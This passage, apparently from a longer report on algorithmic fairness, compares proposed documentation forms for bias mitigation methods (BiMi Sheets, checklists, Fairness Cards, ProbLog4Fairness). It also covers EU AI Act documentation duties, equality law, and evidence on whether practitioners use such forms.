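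Four publicised cases cannot show how often mitigation fails. Gemini attracted attention because it failed, and pymetrics may have agreed to an audit because it expected to pass. Smart Check and VRS are unusual because each had a written definition that outsiders could test. Organisations that never choose a definition leave much less to investigate. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias.

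## Documentation proposals, legal duties and their critics

Amsterdam's register entry described its welfare model as treating groups more equally but did not name a measure of equality. AIF360's documentation leaves similar gaps for some of its methods. Researchers have proposed several standard forms to fill such gaps. The forms differ in who completes them and in whether that person must justify the fairness notion as well as name it.

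### BiMi Sheets

*BiMi sheets for bias mitigation methods* (Defrance, Buyl and colleagues, 2024) presented the first version of the BiMi Sheet, a six-section document that describes a single bias mitigation method. The idea came from datasheets, which describe datasets, and model cards, which describe trained models. Those documents focus on the biases in a dataset or model, whereas a BiMi Sheet covers the kinds of bias a method can handle.

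| Section | What the author states |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Name, authors, version, licence and original paper |
| Method description | Type of method, task and compatible data |
| Pipeline architecture | Stage of intervention and compatible models |
| Fairness type | Kinds of groups, guarantee and fairness notion |
| Implementation constraints | Programming language and required packages |
| Tested use cases | Datasets on which someone has tried the method |

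Most entries are short tags from a shared vocabulary, which makes methods easy to compare, and each section has room for a few sentences of explanation. The fairness section of the sheet for AIF360's reweighing looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Kinds of groups | Binary attribute |
| Guarantee | No fairness guarantee |
| Kind of fairness | Group fairness |
| Fairness notion | Demographic parity |
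| Explanation | Each weight is the expected frequency of a combination of group and label, divided by its observed frequency |

AIF360's documentation provides none of the first four entries in plain words. A developer with four racial groups would learn from the sheet that the method compares only two, and one who needed equalized odds would know to choose another method. But the entry does not explain that the weights produce demographic parity in the training data but not necessarily in the model's decisions. The sheet for optimized preprocessing includes this distinction, so the format allows it.

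The collection published in 2025 began with 24 sheets, but there are hundreds of published methods. Defrance and colleagues planned to ask each method's inventors, and later practitioners, to comment on its sheet. They also planned templates for inventors to write their own sheets.

### Checklists and cards

*Bias Mitigation Methods* (Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) proposes a checklist for anyone who publishes a new method. Five of its ten questions are about where the method can be used. They cover the protected attributes it accepts, the models it works with, the fairness metrics it optimises, how widely the inventors tested it, and its trade-offs. The other five are about law, including which legal definition of fairness the method addresses and whether it still works when information about people's group membership is incomplete.

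Unlike a BiMi Sheet, the checklist includes a question about whether inventors have justified their choice of metric. Inventors can follow the recommendation behind this question by supporting a range of metrics, letting users specify one, or explaining why they chose a particular metric and what notion of fairness it represents. Only the third option requires inventors to give a reason, and the checklist has no question about users' reasons for choosing a metric.

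The paper also shows why a form should include formulas. Waller and colleagues define the true positive rate as the number of correct positive classifications divided by all positive classifications. That is the share of accepted people who are qualified, so their version of "equal opportunity" is predictive parity. In the earlier example with five scores, the equal opportunity cut-offs accept 80% of the qualified people in each group. Under the paper's definition, the rates would instead be 80% and 60%, a gap of 20 points.

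FRAME, the five questions that Krco and colleagues recommend, can also serve as a report, but only after a developer has trained both an ordinary model and a mitigated one. It captures differences between models that a description of the method would miss. For example, two models built with the same method would share a BiMi Sheet even if one accepted far more applicants than the other.

The Fairness Cards of Vladimirova and colleagues are for generative models, whose results depend heavily on how someone tests them. A card has eight mandatory fields:

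- the model and the system around it
- the intended use
- the harms considered, and from whose perspective
- the protected attributes and their combinations
- the evaluation protocol, including prompts, random seeds and refusals
- the metrics and pass marks
- the mitigations applied and their trade-offs
- the plan for monitoring after release

Researchers who evaluate a single model can fill in a shorter card, but companies must describe the system that users encounter, including its safety filters. If a company cannot release its data, it must explain why and say who had access.

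Vladimirova and colleagues argue that existing reports give too little detail to be compared. GPT-5's technical report, for example, gives results on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes, while DeepSeek 3's report contains little or no explicit discussion of bias. They would see less need for the cards if large studies found that fairness results stayed stable across prompts, refusals and scoring methods.

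| Proposal | What it describes | Who completes it | What it records about the fairness notion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiMi Sheet | A method | Its inventor or a third party | The name, with an optional explanation |
| Checklist | A new method | Its inventor | The metric and whether the inventor justified it |
| FRAME | A trained model | The developer | Nothing directly, only the effects on people |
| Fairness Card | A generative model or system | Whoever makes a claim about its fairness | The harms, metrics and pass marks |

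### Making the user choose

A toolkit could also raise an error unless the user names a fairness notion. Fairlearn already does this for reductions. Its class for that method has no default constraint, so anyone who reads the program later can see which one the user chose. But its threshold and adversarial methods default to demographic parity.

Unlike a form, a required setting cannot fall out of date, because the record is part of the program. It would also help with methods that offer no choice of definition. If reweighing required users to type "demographic parity in the training data", they would at least see which definition it uses.

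However, users can choose a fairness notion from a list without understanding it. The practitioners in the study by Balayn and colleagues who took toolkits at face value might pick the first option that runs. Requiring users to choose a notion would also leave other choices at their defaults, such as which groups to compare and how to measure the gap between them.

Guidance while people are choosing a metric might help. In *FairCompass*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a visual tool around a decision tree that leads users to a fairness metric. Clicking on a branch shows an explanation, and clicking on a metric shows charts for the groups the user has selected. They decided against a checklist because earlier research with practitioners suggested it might be tedious and time-consuming.

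A saved path through the tree would record some of the user's reasons, which a setting does not. But whoever designed the tree has already decided which considerations lead to which metric. Liu and colleagues evaluated their tool on a case study, which does not show whether practitioners would choose better with it.

### Stating assumptions about the bias

Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, want to spare users the choice of a fairness notion. Their users instead describe how they think the data became biased, in a programming language called ProbLog that combines logical rules with probabilities. One of their examples has two rules:

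`0.1 :: neg_bias(A) :- poor_neighborhood(A).`

`gets_loan(A) :- can_pay_loan(A), ¬neg_bias(A).`

Under the first rule, bias affects an applicant from a poor neighbourhood with a probability of 10%. Under the second, an applicant gets a loan if they can repay it and bias does not affect them. Among applicants who can repay, those from poor neighbourhoods therefore have a 90% chance of getting a loan, and those from elsewhere are certain to get one.

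The classifier estimates the probability that an applicant can repay, and the rules convert this into the probability that past lenders approved the loan. For someone from a poor neighbourhood, the rules convert an 80% chance of being able to repay into a 72% chance of a recorded approval. Training compares the converted figure with the actual record and adjusts the classifier accordingly. When the bias is only in the labels, the developer can use the classifier without the rules after training.

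The assumed amount of bias largely determines the result. In the earlier example of biased records, 60% of group A and 30% of group B have a positive label, and group A's records are correct. If the user assumes that past decision-makers wrongly rejected some share of B's qualified members and made no other mistakes, then the proportion of B that is qualified is 30% divided by one minus that share.

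| Assumed rate of wrongful rejection in B | Recorded as qualified | Truly qualified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| One third | 30% | 45% |
| One half | 30% | 60% |

All three assumptions fit the same records, though the first accepts the recorded gap as real and the last removes it entirely. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore require users to take the rate from knowledge of the field, or to estimate it from a small sample of cases with both biased and unbiased labels, rather than learn it from the biased data along with the classifier. With such estimates, the method reduced bias in real tabular and image data and outperformed the methods they compared it with.

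The approach still partly depends on a choice between fairness notions. Unless the user states otherwise, Adriaensen and colleagues assume that the true features and labels are unrelated to the protected attribute, a worldview that Friedler and colleagues call "we're all equal". In the example, this assumption leaves only the last row of the table, so the corrected labels satisfy demographic parity.

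It does turn part of the choice into a factual claim that other people can check. An auditor could re-examine 100 of group B's rejected applications and count the mistakes, but could not show from the files that equalized odds is the right goal. Checking facts is less useful when the labels are accurate but reflect an injustice. The framework can model this kind of historical bias, but a user who describes a real difference between groups as a distortion to remove is making a value judgement.

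### What the EU AI Act requires

These proposals are all voluntary, but Article 11 of the EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Under Annex IV, the provider must describe what the system is designed to optimise, its key design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them, and any trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements. The provider must also report the metrics used to test for potentially discriminatory effects.

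Annex IV does not name demographic parity or any other fairness notion, but providers would find it hard to describe a penalty that equalises selection rates under these headings without stating that effect. The requirement to give reasons goes further than a BiMi Sheet, but it does not make any particular notion compulsory. Waller and colleagues note that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not directly enforce non-discrimination. Providers have to show how they tried to ensure it.

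Regulators can ask to see the documentation, but the provider does not have to publish it. A rejected applicant may therefore never learn which definition of fairness a system used, even if the provider has fully recorded it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

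The provider must write the documentation. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. If a company builds a hiring system with AIF360, the provider of that system is the company, not AIF360's developers. Article 25 requires suppliers of tools and components to give the provider of a high-risk system the information it needs, under a written agreement. It exempts suppliers who release tools to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

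AIF360 and Fairlearn both have open-source licences, so this duty does not apply to their developers. The Act only encourages them to document their work. A provider can therefore have a legal duty to explain a design choice that somebody else made and had no duty to disclose. For instance, a provider may have to read AIF360's code to explain its adversarial debiasing.

*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) offers templates to help providers comply. It has separate templates for data, models and applications so that each team documents what it knows. The data template covers biases in the process that generated the data. *TechOps* also recommends keeping each version of a document unchanged, so that someone can later reconstruct how the system worked at the time. This would help if a toolkit changed its default fairness notion between versions, provided somebody had recorded the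 default.

They tried the templates on a dataset of skin tones, a model that picks out human silhouettes in photographs, and a safety system for construction sites. None of these decides who gets a job or a loan, so the trials did not show how well the templates capture a choice between demographic parity and equalized odds.

The engineering association IEEE has also published a standard on algorithmic bias, IEEE 7003-2024. Organisations that follow it keep a "bias profile", a record of how they considered bias over the life of a system. Toolkit developers could follow it too, but it is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it.

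### Whether the notion fits equality law

A provider could fully document its fairness notion and still have chosen one that fits the law badly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, argue that some notions fit EU equality law better than others. They call a notion "bias preserving" if a classifier that reproduced every label in the data without error would satisfy it, because such a notion permits the classifier to repeat any discrimination in the labels. They call all other notions "bias transforming".

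The perfect classifier in the example of 200 applicants satisfies equalized odds, equal opportunity and predictive parity, so all three are bias preserving. It violates demographic parity, so demographic parity is bias transforming. Wachter and colleagues argue that EU equality law aims at substantive equality, which means reducing inequalities inherited from the past as well as treating people alike today. A bias-preserving notion takes those inherited inequalities as a neutral starting point, so Wachter and colleagues want anyone who uses one to justify that choice.

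Waller and colleagues favour a measure that compares groups' selection rates among people who share some legitimate characteristic, such as the rates at which men and women with the same level of education are selected for interview. As with the measure that Kamiran and colleagues proposed, somebody has to decide which characteristics are legitimate. If one group had worse access to universities, comparing only people with the same degree hides that disadvantage.

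The argument is more persuasive about what to measure than about how to close a gap. Waller and colleagues describe a model that selects four of ten men and two of ten women for interview. A mitigation method changes this to three of each, which raises the ratio of selection rates from 50% to 100%. But if the extra woman is selected because she is a woman, they regard this as positive discrimination, which British law prohibits with narrow exceptions. Equality law can therefore support equal selection rates as a goal but forbid some ways of achieving them.

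Courts may also pay less attention to metrics than researchers do. Waller and colleagues report that courts applying EU law have rarely given statistical measures much weight and preferred to look at the context of each case. The team found little case law on automated decisions.

Documentation could still matter in court. In the EU and the UK, a claimant must first present evidence of disproportionate harm to a protected group. The organisation must then either show that the protected characteristic did not cause the difference, or justify it as a necessary and proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. Waller and colleagues expect that the organisation would have to explain the metrics it chose. British public bodies can be liable simply for failing to show that they gave equality enough consideration. A written record of group-specific thresholds might therefore help a claimant, but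 having no record could also count against the organisation.

### Objections to standard forms

One objection is that short tags oversimplify, and some of the BiMi Sheets support it. The 2024 sample sheet for error-parity explained that the method measures unfairness as an absolute difference, but the fairness section of the later version lists the notions without this explanation. The sheet for Fairlearn's correlation remover has the tag "removing dataset correlations" in place of a fairness notion, which describes what the method does to the data but not what would make the resulting decisions fair.

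Tags can also be wrong. The sheet for Fairlearn's threshold method lists predictive parity, which requires the share of accepted people who are qualified to be equal across groups, but the method has no such option. It can equalise selection rates, true and false positive rates, and true and false negative rates. A developer who relied on the sheet would discover the mistake when they tried to select predictive parity. A similar mistake would be harder to catch if the method didn't let developers choose the fairness notion.

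These are reasons to check the sheets against the code and add formulas, not to do without the sheets. Other researchers can at least find and correct a wrong tag in a public sheet. The sheets also include some details that the audit of toolkit documentation did not cover. For example, the sheets for FAIRRET and error-parity state whether the method works with scores or decisions.

Vladimirova and colleagues also consider the objection that a standard card could encourage box-ticking and give harmful systems an air of objectivity. They reply that a Fairness Card standardises what people disclose, not what counts as fair, so disagreements become easier to see. This reply answers the concern about objectivity better than the one about box-ticking. They acknowledge that a company could choose prompts that make its model look good. The model they tested, for instance, would have looked much better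 to someone who saw only its human resources memos and not its stories. A card would show that a company had tested only memos, but a reader would have to know why that mattered.

How much an inventor discloses depends partly on how the questions are worded. Some questions in the checklist of Waller and colleagues require specific information, such as which metrics the method optimises. But six of the ten ask only whether the inventor has evaluated, considered or discussed something, and an inventor could answer yes to those while disclosing very little. A question such as "Which error does this method equalise, and why is that error the one that matters?" would require the inventor to name the error and justify the choice.

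Critics also point out that no form can replace judgement about context. Someone who writes a BiMi Sheet for reweighing cannot know whether a future user's labels record loan repayments or the opinions of biased managers. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (2025) examined 62 open-source fairness tools, of which 32 include bias mitigation. Of the tools that analyse data or models rather than offer guidance, 82% do not specify an area of application in their documentation.

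The portability trap is the mistake of reusing a method where it does not fit. A form can reduce the risk of this by making a mismatch visible. A developer who reads "equal false positive rates" on the form can ask who suffers from a false positive in the new setting. Only someone who knows that setting can answer, so the provider's documentation needs its own explanation even if the toolkit's is complete.

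### Whether people complete the forms and act on them

Model cards are older than BiMi Sheets and Fairness Cards, so they provide better evidence of how developers use a form in practice. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. A fairness notion would usually belong under evaluation or limitations, so developers may often omit it if the form makes it optional.

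Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads of those models then rose moderately. This gives developers a reason to write cards, but it does not show that users chose more suitable models.

*Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (Boyd, 2021) came closer to testing whether documentation changes how people think. Boyd asked 23 engineers to think aloud while they worked on a problem using a dataset chosen for its ethical flaws. The 11 who received a datasheet consulted it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12.

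The study was small, and engineers thinking aloud for a researcher may read more carefully than they would at work. The practitioners whom Yan and colleagues interviewed had little time for reducing bias in their jobs. An engineer who learns from a BiMi Sheet that reweighing aims at demographic parity also still has to decide whether that is the right goal, and may need a manager's permission to use something else.
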